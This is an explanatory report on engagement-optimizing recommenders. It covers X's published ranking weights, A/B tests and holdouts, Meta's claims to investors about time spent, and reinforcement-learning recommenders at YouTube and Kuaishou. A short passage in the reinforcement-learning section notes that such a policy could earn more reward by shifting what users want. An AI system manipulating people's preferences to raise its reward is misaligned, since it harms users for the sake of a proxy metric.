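# Engagement-optimizing recommenders and AI influence over human behavior

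## What is an engagement-optimizing recommender, and what can it change in people?

A recommender is a system that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user from a large pool. Recommenders fill the main feeds of Instagram, Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X, and they pick the products Amazon shows shoppers. Most large recommenders aim to increase engagement, meaning user behavior the service can record, such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments, shares and return visits. An engagement-optimizing recommender predicts how a user will respond to each item and shows the items it predicts will get the most engagement. The main alternative is a chronological feed, which orders posts by posting time and needs no prediction about the reader.

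According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), recommenders earn money for their owners by raising engagement, and recommended items now make up the overwhelming majority of the content people consume on these services.

### From ratings to behavior

Early recommenders relied heavily on what people said they liked. During the Netflix Prize (2006–2010), a public contest to predict how viewers would rate films, the dominant method was matrix factorization. It gives every user and every film a short list of numbers, multiplies the matching numbers, and adds the results to get a score. If one number stood for romance and another for comedy, a viewer at (0.9, 0.1) and a film at (0.8, 0.3) would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Real models used 20 to 100 such numbers and learned them from data, so nobody had to label a film as romantic.

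Ratings have drawbacks. Few people give them, and one person's three stars is another's four. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, trace how the field came to prefer behavioral signals, which are far more plentiful and reflect what people do rather than what they say. The choice among behavioral signals also mattered. YouTube at first relied on click rate, then moved around 2011–2012 to watch time and session length. One explanation is that clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails, and another is that longer sessions sell more advertising. These could both be true, and whether watch time is a good measure of satisfaction is still disputed.

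### Retrieval and prediction

X is the only major social network that publishes parts of its recommendation code, so it offers the clearest view of how a single feed request is handled. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, complained in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that an earlier release was "redacted" and offered only a pretense of transparency. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the August 2026 release is 10 to 15 times larger and includes the parameters that weigh different signals, but X held back the systems that use Grok, its AI model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reported X's claim that outside researchers managed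 to train and run the scoring system before publication. The most detailed explanation of the August code is a blog post, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author traced the code with the help of an AI tool, so some of its figures may be misreadings.

The largest services hold hundreds of millions of items, too many for a ranking model to evaluate each time someone opens the app. A step called retrieval, which takes less computation, first narrows the pool. According to X's documentation, its retrieval step draws on recent posts from accounts the user follows and on posts that a machine-learning search finds elsewhere on the network. Searches of this kind usually use a two-tower design, a modern form of matrix factorization with many more inputs. One neural network turns the user into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each item, and the system fetches the items whose numbers best match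 the user's. On X, retrieval yields a few thousand candidates.

The ranking model then predicts how the user will respond to each candidate. X's model is a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies chatbots, and the company adapted it from Grok. For each post, it makes about sixty predictions, including the chances that the user will like, reply to, repost or report the post, copy its link, or follow, mute or block its author, and the number of seconds the user will spend looking at it. The model scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so X can reuse scores for three minutes when someone refreshes the feed.

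### The value model

Sixty predictions do not put posts in order. For that, the service needs a value model, a weighted sum that turns the predictions into one score per item:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability or amount of each response)

Take two videos and three responses. Likes have a weight of 1, comments 10, and each expected minute of viewing 0.5.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Expected minutes | Score, comment weight 10 | Score, comment weight 1 |
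|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Video B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

Video A scores 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.45, and video B scores 0.04 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.74, so B ranks first. If the comment weight is cut to 1, A ranks first, 0.36 to 0.29. The order flips at a comment weight of 2.75. The ranking model and its predictions are the same in both cases, and the order changes only because people at the company chose a different weight.

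X's actual weights in the August code are 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for a copied link, 0.004 for a second of viewing and −234 for a report. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) is wrong. Rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score. On the three responses in the table, X's weights would give video A a score of 0.22 and B about 0.37. A predicted one-in-a-thousand chance that the user reports A would subtract 0.234, which is more than A's whole score.

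Companies adjust these numbers often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* observed after Twitter first published its formula in 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a reply then counted for 27 reposts and a like for half a repost, so a reply was worth 54 likes. In the 2026 code, a reply is worth 10 likes. The two sets of weights belong to different models, so the comparison is rough, but the change is large.

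In July 2026 X began to favor posts from mutual followers, a change that Hutchinson (2026) remarked in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* should hardly have been necessary. The August code raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by people the user follows who follow back. If video A came from such a person and B did not, A's score would rise from 0.22 to 0.37, just above B's 0.366. The change is narrow because a mutual follower's post with little chance of a reply gains almost nothing.

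X changes the predictions as well as the weights, so the August release is best read as a snapshot. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced a new ranking model that better predicts viewing time and a new retrieval model that looks for posts people read to the end, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. It is still unclear how these models affect people's feeds.

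### Rules, logging and retraining

X adjusts the weighted sums before it selects posts. It reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author. The first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 percent, the third 43.75 percent, and so on to a floor of 25 percent. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 percent of their score. X also penalizes posts that are too similar to one another and makes a small allowance for little-known authors, occasionally moving one of their posts high enough to be considered. It then selects 50 posts and runs visibility checks, which can drop a post or hide it behind a warning. The checks are stricter for posts from accounts the user does not follow. The user sees 35 posts, and the other 15 replace any that the checks remove.

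The app then logs what the user does with them, and errors in this log directly affect the recommendations. In November 2026 Musk apologized for a fault in X's iPhone app that had counted video watch time twice. Punto Informatico's *Musk si scusa* explained that the recommender treats watch time as a sign of interest, so even a brief look could pass for strong interest, and video took up more of the feed. Musk called the result "video slop". He gave no date for the repair, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk annonce un correctif sur X pour limiter les vidéos indésirables*, and did not say whether the fault also affected Android or the web version.

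Finally, the logs become training data for the next version of the model. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes a cycle in which behavior becomes data, data shapes the algorithm, the algorithm determines what people see, and what they see affects their behavior again. The system therefore partly shapes the data it learns from. People can respond only to items they were shown, so a missing click may mean that they weren't interested or that the item never appeared. They also pay more attention to items at the top.

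The MusicLab experiment, which Lerman recounts, shows that this effect can be strong even without personalization. Participants rated songs by unknown artists, and the site ranked the songs by earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but which songs did so varied widely between identical settings, and a song's quality, as judged in a control condition, poorly predicted its success.

### A/B tests and holdouts

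Companies mainly use A/B tests to decide whether to keep a change. In an A/B test, a random group of users gets the changed system and the rest stay on the old one. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in average behavior that is too large to be luck must come from the change.

Suppose a service tests the comment weight from the example on two groups of 1,000 people, showing each person whichever video ranks first. If the predictions are accurate, the group with weight 1 sees video A and produces about 500 minutes of viewing, 100 likes and 10 comments. The group with weight 10 sees video B and produces about 400 minutes, 40 likes and 50 comments. The test measures these differences, but which result is better again depends on what the company has decided to value.

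Most real changes are much smaller. By a standard calculation, detecting a rise in the comment rate from 1 percent to 1.01 percent takes about 16 million people in each group. A service with a billion users can run such tests routinely, but an outside researcher who recruits a few thousand volunteers cannot detect effects this small. A/B tests can also mislead. They often run for only a week or two, and people may respond to a novelty and then tire of it. The groups can also affect each other, because a comment by someone in one group may appear in the feed of someone in the other.

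In a holdout, a company keeps a random group of users off new features for months and compares them with everyone else to measure the combined effect of all the changes in that period. This effect can be much smaller than the sum of the effects found in individual tests, for example when two features compete for the same spare minutes. X's published code contains a related mechanism that can withhold a fixed share of post-and-viewer pairs for experiments, but it is set to zero by default, so outsiders cannot learn the combined effect of X's changes from that code.

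### Exposure, attention, behavior and preference

A recommender's "influence" can mean a change in at least four things: what people see (exposure); how long they look (attention); what they do, such as commenting, buying or voting (behavior); and what they want or believe (preference). Evidence that a recommender changes one of these is not enough to show that it changes the next, as the comment-weight test illustrates.

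When the weight goes from 1 to 10, everybody in the second group sees video B instead of A. Viewing falls from 500 minutes to 400, so the video the system promotes holds attention less well. Comments rise fivefold even though people watch less, while likes drop by more than half. The fifty comments don't show whether people prefer B, because the commenters may enjoy a good argument or may be correcting a mistake in a video they wish they had never seen.

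To learn whether the feed had changed what people want, the company would need another measurement. A month later, it could put both groups back on the same feed and let them choose freely between videos like A and videos like B. If the second group now chose B more often, that would be some evidence that its preferences had changed. The company could also ask people directly what they want. Lerman argues for doing this more, because research often treats behavior, preference and value as interchangeable when they are not. A person's impulsive wants can differ from their considered ones.

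The same caution applies to X's shift toward reading time. Spending a long time on a post does not show that it was accurate or useful, a point made in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Steady engagement also does not show that opinions stayed the same, since somebody could watch as much political video as before, leave no more comments, and still come away with a different opinion.

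### Optimization power

Optimization power is how far a system can move outcomes toward its objective, compared with what would have happened without it. For a recommender, the objective is usually the value model's score or a business measure such as time spent.

Suppose the comment weight in the two-video example stays at 10, and half of all users respond as in the table, while for the other half the figures for A and B are swapped. A recommender that cannot distinguish the two groups averages a score of 0.595 whichever video it shows. One that can distinguish them shows each user the better video and averages 0.74, about 24 percent more. The gain comes entirely from better prediction, since the videos, people and weights are the same. The gain is also limited, because no recommender can show a user something better than the best item in the pool.

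Any such figure depends on the comparison. A better model adds nothing over a feed that would have shown everyone the right video anyway. An A/B test usually compares a new version with the one before it, and a holdout compares it with a version from some months ago. Neither measures the difference from a chronological feed or from not using the app. The figure also depends on the objective. A recommender may have a lot of optimization power over minutes watched but very little over what its users believe, so a measurement of the first can't be used as an estimate of the second.

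## How much engagement do companies credit to better recommendation models?

On Meta's quarterly calls with investors, executives regularly credit better recommendations with increasing the time people spend on its apps. For the second quarter of 2025, they put the gain at 5 percent on Facebook and 6 percent on Instagram. The later figures in the table come from Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) and *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Reels is Meta's short-video format, Threads is its text-based rival to X, and a session is roughly one visit to an app.

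| Quarter | Metric | Change | Compared with | What Meta credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | Time on Facebook | +5% | Not stated | Better recommendations |
| Q2 2025 | Time on Instagram | +6% | Not stated | Better recommendations |
| Q3 2025 | Time on Facebook | +5% | Not stated | Better recommendations |
| Q3 2025 | Time on Threads | +10% | Not stated | Ranking changes made in that quarter |
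| Q3 2025 | Video time on Instagram | Over +30% | "Since last year" | No specific cause |
| Q3 2025 | Time on Facebook and Instagram, US | Double digits | A year earlier | Video, plus non-video time on Facebook |
| Q2 2026 | Time on Instagram, worldwide | Double digits | A year earlier | "Largely" better Feed and Reels recommendations |
| Q2 2026 | Video time on Facebook, worldwide | +9% | A year earlier | No specific cause |
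| Q2 2026 | Video time on Facebook, US and Canada | Over +10% | A year earlier | Ranking improvements |
| Q2 2026 | Sessions on Instagram | +0.15% | Not stated | One Reels ranking release |

These percentages do not all measure the same thing. A year-over-year figure compares total use in a quarter with total use in the same quarter a year earlier, so it reflects the effects of everything that happened in between, including new users, new features and events such as the 2026 World Cup, which began in June. A lift is the difference an A/B test finds, so it reflects only the change being tested.

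The Threads figure sounds like a lift, because Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said the ranking changes made in that quarter alone produced it. Threads was also a young service, with about 150 million daily users at the time, and may have had more room for easy improvements than Facebook. The 5 percent for Facebook is harder to interpret. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said better recommendations "led to" it, which suggests a lift, but PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reported it as growth in time spent. If it was the year's whole growth, Zuckerberg was crediting the recommender with all of it.

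Growth in video time can also overstate growth in total time, because some of it replaces other use of the same app. Suppose half the time on an app goes to video and half to everything else. If video grows by 30 percent and everything else shrinks by 10 percent, total time grows by 10 percent (0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.10). An investor who hears only the video figure would overestimate the app's growth by a factor of three.

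Press reports of Meta's October 2026 call add less evidence than they seem to. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* mentioned an 8.3 percent rise in clicks on Facebook ads, a 15.7 percent rise in conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want), a 1 percent rise in conversions inside apps in an Instagram pilot, and 9 million small businesses using Meta's AI ad tools. All four figures had already appeared in the July remarks, so they are not evidence of new gains in the third quarter, and none of them measures time spent.

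Ad impressions, the number of ads Meta shows, offer a rough check on the claims about time because Meta reports them in the same form every quarter. They grew by 14 percent in both the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. In its October 2026 results, Meta (2026) reported growth of 10 percent in impressions and 3 percent in daily users across its apps, which means about 6.8 percent more ads per daily user (1.10 ÷ 1.03 = 1.068). If people saw ads at the same rate as before, time per daily user also grew by about 6.8 percent. But Meta adjusts how many ads it shows, and it named those adjustments as one cause of the growth it reported in July, so the real growth in time could be higher or lower.

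### From one release to a year of growth

The 0.15 percent in the table, though much smaller than the other figures, comes from what Meta called its largest single-release ranking improvement on Reels so far. The release introduced a new model design that uses more of each person's viewing history and computes its predictions faster. Li gave the gain as 15 basis points, or hundredths of a percent, which means the release added about one and a half visits to Instagram for every 1,000.

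How many releases of that size would it take to produce growth of 10 percent? If each one multiplies sessions by 1.0015, the number n must satisfy

1.0015ⁿ = 1.10, so n = ln 1.10 ÷ ln 1.0015 ≈ 63.6

That means 64 releases in a year, or one every five or six days, each of them as good as the best Reels release Meta had ever made. Smaller releases would have to come far more often, and larger ones less often:

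| Lift per release | Releases needed for 10% growth |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 191 |
| 0.15% | 64 |
| 0.5% | 20 |
| 1% | 10 |

It would be wrong to conclude that Meta's yearly figures are inflated, because the calculation compares sessions with minutes. Total time on an app is the product of three quantities:

total minutes = people × sessions per person × minutes per session

Total time spent could grow 10 percent through 3 percent more people, 2 percent more sessions per person and 4.7 percent more minutes per session (1.03 × 1.02 × 1.047 = 1.10). A better video feed probably affects the length of sessions more than their number, since the person has already opened the app when the recommender chooses the next video. Li said the Reels release did particularly well on time spent and reshares, but she gave no number for either. If it raised time spent by 0.5 percent, 20 releases like it would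 produce growth of about 10 percent.

Engagement can also grow for reasons unrelated to ranking. New people join, a company makes its video tab more prominent or adds a format that people like, or a competitor's app gets worse and some of its users switch. Growth can also understate the effect of better recommendations. If TikTok improves its recommender too, Instagram may have to improve its own just to keep the time people already spend there, so a year of flat engagement could hide a large effect.

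Adding up the measured lifts of individual releases tends to overstate their total effect, even apart from the novelty effects and overlaps between features that make short tests misleading. Companies mostly keep the changes that test well, and some changes test well by luck. Suppose many changes each truly raise sessions by 0.05 percent, measured with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. If a company launches only those with a statistically significant lift (at least 0.098 percent, by the usual threshold), the launched changes will show an average lift of about 0.125 percent, two and a half times their true effect, even if every test is run correctly.

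Larger tests reduce this error, and Meta can run very large ones. If the standard deviation of sessions per user is about equal to the average, detecting a lift of 0.15 percent takes around 7 million people in each group, or well under 1 percent of Instagram's 2 billion daily users. Meta could therefore measure a lift this small reliably, although it has not published the size or length of the test.

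The number of releases may also be rising. Li said that Meta had increased the number of launches by its "ranking agents", AI systems that test changes to the recommender, in the first half of 2026. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), she said that the company is gradually working toward agents that improve the recommender on their own. More launches do not guarantee more engagement, especially if agents mainly find the small gains that engineers had no time for. But automating some of the work makes 64 useful releases a year more plausible.

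### Tests that other companies have published

Chinese video companies have published more detail about their tests than Meta gives investors. Kuaishou, a short-video company, built OneRec, a single model that generates recommendations in place of separate retrieval and ranking steps. Kuaishou's 2025 technical report on OneRec describes a one-week A/B test on 5 percent of the company's traffic. Time spent in the app rose by 0.54 percent on Kuaishou and by 1.24 percent on Kuaishou Lite, a lighter version of the app. Increasing time spent by ten percent would take 18 gains of the smaller size or 8 of the larger, and few companies can replace most of their recommender several times a year. The test compared OneRec only with Kuaishou's existing recommender, and a week is too short to show whether the gain lasted.

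ByteDance, which developed TikTok, reported a test of a larger ranking model called RankMixer on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. The model had about 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) as the previous model. It raised total time in the app by about 1 percent and the number of days people used the app by about 0.3 percent, which fits the idea that better ranking lengthens visits more than it brings people back. If the same ratio of roughly three to one held on Instagram, which is only a guess, a 0.15 percent rise in sessions would go with a rise of about 0.5 percent in time.

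Meta reports much larger percentage gains for advertising, such as the 8.3 percent rise in ad clicks, partly because clicks are rare. If people click on one ad in 100, an 8.3 percent rise means less than one extra click per 1,000 ads shown. Time spent is already large and has to compete with work, sleep and other apps. Meta also credited the rise in ad clicks to several systems together, and did not say whether it had tested them as a single change. A better ad recommender can change what people buy without keeping them on the app any longer, so these numbers are evidence of influence over behavior, not attention.

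### What "healthy scaling laws" could mean for engagement

In July 2026 Li told investors that Meta had been continuously pre-training a large model on recommendation data and observing "healthy scaling laws". Pre-training is a first, general round of training, before a company adapts a model to a particular job. A scaling law is a regular relationship between the resources used to train a model and how wrong its predictions are. In language models it often takes a form like this:

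error = floor + a × C⁻ᵇ

Here C is the amount of computation, and the floor is the error that no amount of computation removes. Researchers fit a and b to the results of training runs of different sizes. If b is 0.1, ten times as much computation removes about 21 percent of the error above the floor, and another tenfold increase removes 21 percent of what is left. A company can train small models and extend the curve to estimate how good an expensive model will be before paying for it.

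Li did not give the curve, its exponent, the range of model sizes or the kind of error. "Healthy" presumably means that the error kept falling as expected when Meta added resources. The claim is about a research project, not the models that fill people's feeds. On the follow-up call, Li said that Meta had begun early validation of recommenders built around large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and would look to add parts of them to its current system.

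Those plans would change how the recommender represents a video. Meta's current models rank items partly by content ID, which carries little information about what the item contains. A model learns what an ID means mostly from how people respond to it, so it has little to go on for a video posted five minutes ago. Meta wants to replace content IDs with semantic IDs, codes that describe the content. Two videos about baking sourdough would have similar codes, so the model could use what it learned from an older video to recommend a new one. Meta eventually hopes to have one model that produces the codes of the items a person should see next, much as a chatbot produces the next word, and then finds the matching posts or ads.

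Even with a perfect scaling curve, lower prediction error would not increase engagement at a fixed rate. In the previous section's example, two groups of users prefer opposite videos. The right video produces a score of 0.74 and the wrong one 0.45, so a recommender that picks the wrong video 20 percent of the time averages 0.682. Cutting its mistakes to 10 percent raises the average to 0.711, a gain of 4.3 percent. Halving them again, to 5 percent, gains 2.0 percent, and halving them once more gains 1.0 percent. Each step reduces mistakes by the same proportion, but the gain in engagement shrinks by about half. ByteDance's result is consistent with this pattern, as a model 100 times larger added about 1 percent to time in the app.

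Real feeds may have more room to improve than this suggests, because they choose from thousands of candidates rather than two, and the pool keeps changing. Meta said that over half of the recommended posts in Instagram's main feed were less than a day old, more than double the share a year earlier. A recommender that relies on past responses makes most of its mistakes on new posts, so a model that understands content could still gain a lot. A larger supply of posts, including posts made with AI, would also raise the score of the best available item. Diminishing returns are likely for any fixed pool, but nobody outside these companies knows how close they are to the limit.

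Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that Meta's core business could profitably use much more computation than the company had been able to provide. Li said in July 2026 that extra capacity had been extremely valuable for services like Reels, and that she expected further gains in engagement into 2027. According to PPC Land, Meta improved its large advertising model, GEM, so that a given amount of added data and computation brought twice the benefit it had before. This is the most specific of these claims about returns to computation, but it concerns advertising. As of July, Meta planned $130 billion to $145 billion of capital spending for 2026, but it has not reported how much of that goes to recommenders rather than chatbots, AI agents or computing capacity it may sell to others. Without that breakdown, outsiders cannot work out how many extra minutes of use a given amount of computation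 produces.

### How far to trust the figures

Meta is unlikely to have invented these numbers, because US securities law makes it risky for executives to mislead investors about important facts. But it chose different ones to report each time, so these remarks can't be used to track a single metric from mid-2025 to mid-2026. The 2025 calls gave a percentage for total time on Facebook, while the July 2026 call gave one only for video time on Facebook. The October 2025 call included time on Threads, while the July 2026 call gave the number of monthly users instead. The phrase "double digits" is also vague, since it could mean 10 percent or 40.

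None of the figures comes with a published method, a description of the control group or a margin of error. Executives have a reason to link engagement to AI while they are asking shareholders to accept very large spending on data centers. But Meta also has a reason to be cautious, because talk of rising time spent can be awkward in court. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to about $18.59 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health. It is hard to tell which pressure is stronger. Better ranking has probably increased the time people spend on Meta's apps, since published tests elsewhere found effects in the same direction, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

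A published long-run holdout would answer much of this question. Suppose Meta had kept a random 1 percent of Instagram users, about 20 million people, on the mid-2025 ranking system for a year while giving them the same new features as everyone else. It could then compare average minutes per person in the two groups. If time rose by 10 percent for everyone else and by 7 percent in the holdout, better ranking would account for a gain of about 2.8 percent (1.10 ÷ 1.07 = 1.028). If the holdout's time rose by only 1 percent, better ranking would account for a gain of about 8.9 percent. Meta's public statements are compatible with both results, which would imply very different estimates of how powerful these models are.

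A frozen model has no data on creators and topics that appeared after its last training run, so comparing against it would exaggerate the benefit of the new design. Meta could avoid this by retraining the old model on fresh data, but that data would include behavior shaped by the new model. The company would also have to count everyone it originally assigned to each group, including people who stopped using the app, because dropping them would hide any effect on whether people leave. If it reported sessions, active days and minutes for the same people, with margins of error, outsiders could see whether a gain like 0.15 percent in sessions goes with a much larger gain in time.

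## Can a recommender be trained to raise use over weeks instead of clicks now?

The Douyin test suggested that better predictions lengthen visits more than they bring people back. A company that wants people to return next week could instead train its recommender on that outcome. YouTube, Kuaishou, Spotify and others have trained recommenders on outcomes beyond the next click, but most of their published tests measured viewing or listening rather than how often people returned. Two tests at Kuaishou did measure returns, and the gains were under half a percent.

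### Why predicting the next click is short-sighted

*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) reports that the podcasts a Spotify listener is most likely to try are often not the ones they are most likely to stick with. Suppose 30 percent of listeners would try a celebrity interview show and hear two hours of it over the next two months, while 10 percent would try a history show and hear 12 hours. Recommending the interview show would produce an average of 0.6 hours of listening per person who sees the recommendation (0.3 × 2), and recommending the history show would produce 1.2 (0.1 × 12). A recommender that ranks shows by predicted clicks would still pick the interview show.

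Predicting watch time discourages misleading thumbnails, but it credits a video only with the time people spend watching it and doesn't account for whether they then leave the app or come back the next day. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) also warn in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* that relying too heavily on immediate responses can confine people to a few topics, which makes the service worse for them over time.

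### Recommendation as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system to choose actions that raise the total reward over a sequence of steps. Applied to a feed, its terms mean the following:

| Symbol | Term | Meaning in a recommender |
|---|---|---|
| s | State | What the system knows about the user at this moment, such as viewing history and time of day |
| a | Action | The item to show, or a slate, which is a set of items shown together |
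| r | Reward | A number recorded after the action, such as minutes watched |
| π | Policy | The rule for choosing, written π(a\|s), the probability of showing item a in state s |
| γ | Discount factor | How much a later reward counts against an immediate one |

The system tries to maximize the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the system again predicts just the next response. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for 35 percent of an immediate one, and a reward fifty steps later for half a percent. If each step is one video, a person can watch enough videos in one evening that rewards from the next day count for almost nothing. Maystre and colleagues note that two earlier RL systems, one for news and one for products, used discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9 with one recommendation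 per step. A recommender trained with RL can therefore give almost no weight to what happens next week.

RL also allows the user's state to change in response to what the system shows, so a policy could in principle earn more reward by changing what people want.

### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

A recommender needs a real person for every trial, whereas an RL system learning a board game can play millions of rounds against itself. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) therefore trained the recommender in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* on YouTube's logs of past recommendations. It chose among millions of videos and was one of many retrieval systems that passed candidates to a separate ranking model.

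They used an algorithm called REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely if reward followed it. Each logged recommendation changes the model's parameters in proportion to

R × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here R is the return after the recommendation, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to adjust the parameters to raise the probability of recommending video a in state s. A video the user did not click earned no reward. Chen and colleagues added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so "long-term" in this system meant roughly the rest of the day.

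A recommender trained on logs is biased toward whatever the old system showed. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old policy had shown the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without a correction, the new policy learns to choose each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it, so it chooses the best item 4.5 percent of the time, as often as the worst.

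The correction multiplies each update by an importance weight:

π(a|s) ÷ β(a|s)

The numerator is the probability that the new policy would show the item, and β(a|s) is the probability that the old policy showed it. Suppose the new policy would show each of the ten items 10 percent of the time. The old policy showed the best item 1.8 percent of the time, so each of its appearances in the log counts 5.5 times. The worst item appeared 18.2 percent of the time, so each of its appearances counts 0.55 times. With these weights, the simulated policy learned to choose the best item. YouTube's logs came from many systems and did not include the old policy's probabilities, so Chen and colleagues trained another part of the network to estimate β.

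YouTube also shows several videos at once, and the importance weight alone teaches a policy to put nearly all its probability on the single best one. If the system draws K videos from the policy, the chance that a given video appears is 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. The slope of that expression gives an additional factor for each update:

K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹

YouTube set K to 16. For a video with a probability of 0.001, the factor is 15.8, so training raises its probability quickly. At 0.1 the factor is 3.3. At 0.3 the video already has a 99.7 percent chance of appearing, and the factor falls to 0.08, which leaves room for other videos to gain probability. In a simulation with two slots and two good items, the second-best item kept roughly 40 percent of the probability, according to the reading of the chart in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

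Chen and colleagues then tested the parts one after another on live traffic:

| Change | Compared with | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing some randomly sampled videos and training on the results | Always showing the most probable videos | +0.07% | Not given |
| Importance weight | Training on reward alone | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K factor, K = 16 | Importance weight alone | +0.85% | −0.16% |

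The importance weight nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most frequently chosen videos. Chen and colleagues took the 0.53 percent rise in videos viewed as a sign that people were enjoying YouTube more. But they also counted it as an improvement when the top-K factor slightly lowered the number of videos viewed and raised viewing time, so it is unclear which number measures enjoyment.

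These tests are also weak evidence about long horizons. Both groups in each test used the same reward, so the 0.85 percent measures the benefit of handling multi-video pages correctly, not the benefit of looking several hours ahead. The three gains can't simply be added together, because each improved system became the control for the next test.

### SlateQ

A second YouTube experiment compared short and long horizons more directly. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, wanted to estimate the long-term value of a whole slate. Learning a separate value for every slate is impossible at this scale, since a ranking model that fills ten places from 300 candidates has more than 10¹⁸ slates to choose from. Their method, SlateQ, calculates the value of a slate from the values of its items:

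Q(s, A) = sum over items i in A of P(i|s, A) × Q̄(s, i)

Q(s, A) is the value of showing slate A to a user in state s. P(i|s, A) is the probability that the user picks item i from that slate. Q̄(s, i) is the value of the user watching item i, which is the engagement with that item plus the discounted value of everything expected to follow.

The formula assumes that users pick at most one item from a slate, and that the items they don't pick affect neither their engagement nor their later behavior. The first assumption is reasonable for YouTube, where people watch one video at a time. The second, which Ie and colleagues treat as a simplification, is less certain, because a thumbnail that someone ignores may still make them curious later.

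Suppose a page has room for two of the three videos below. A video's appeal sets how likely the user is to pick it, and picking nothing has an appeal of 1.

| Video | Appeal | Minutes now | Long-term value in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a prank clip | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B, the first episode of a series | 0.5 | 4 | 14 |
| C, a lecture | 0.25 | 2 | 8 |

If the page shows A and B, the user picks A with probability 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4 and B with probability 0.2. The page is worth 2.0 minutes now (0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 4) and 4.0 minutes in the long term (0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 14). If the page shows B and C, it is worth only 1.4 minutes now but 5.1 in the long term. A recommender that maximizes only immediate minutes shows A and B, even though the prank clip takes clicks away from the series.

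Calculating the best slate takes time, so YouTube's live version instead ranked videos by appeal times long-term value, which gives 3 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C. In this example, the shortcut also chooses A and B and misses the better slate. Ie and colleagues found that it worked well in simulations, but a version fast enough to run live can lose some of the theoretical benefit.

For three weeks, Ie and colleagues gave a small share of YouTube users a homepage ranked with these long-term values. The control group had the existing recommender, which used predicted immediate engagement. Both versions had the same network design and inputs, so the training target is the likely cause of any difference. The new version produced a statistically significant increase in engagement time throughout the test. Ie and colleagues plotted the increase but didn't state a percentage in the text. Training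 discounted later rewards by the time between visits, not the number of videos, and limited each user's sequence to an undisclosed number of days.

Gains can be much larger when the goal is to extend a single visit. In *RecoMind* (2025), engineers at a video streaming service tested an RL policy on 40 million users against a policy that looked one step ahead. The RL policy increased videos watched by 8.85 percent and "long watches", which only had to last ten seconds, by 15.81 percent. Feedback within a visit arrives quickly, which makes it much easier to learn from than a decision to come back next month.

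### Rewards that stand in for coming back

Wang and colleagues, at Google, studied 2 million infrequent users of a platform with billions of users. Only 2.3 percent had become frequent visitors five months later. When the researchers followed users for ten months, the median change took 14 weeks. Few users provide a useful signal about what makes people visit more often, and the signal comes late.

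So Wang and colleagues looked for surrogates, earlier behavior that predicts the later outcome. The best predictors were variety in the topics a person watched and short gaps between visits to the homepage. A model that used such patterns reached an AUC of 0.69. Given one user who became a frequent visitor and one who did not, it would rank the first higher 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

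They measured variety by entropy, D = −Σ p ln p, where p is each topic's share of what a user watched over two weeks. They then changed the reward in a REINFORCE recommender:

new reward = old reward × exp[5 × (D after − D before)]

If someone has watched 19 cooking videos and one travel video, a second travel video raises D from 0.199 to 0.314, so its reward is multiplied by 1.79. Another cooking video instead lowers D slightly, and its reward is multiplied by 0.97. In a separate test, an item earned 11 times its usual reward if the user watched it and then returned to the homepage for another substantial viewing within a set time.

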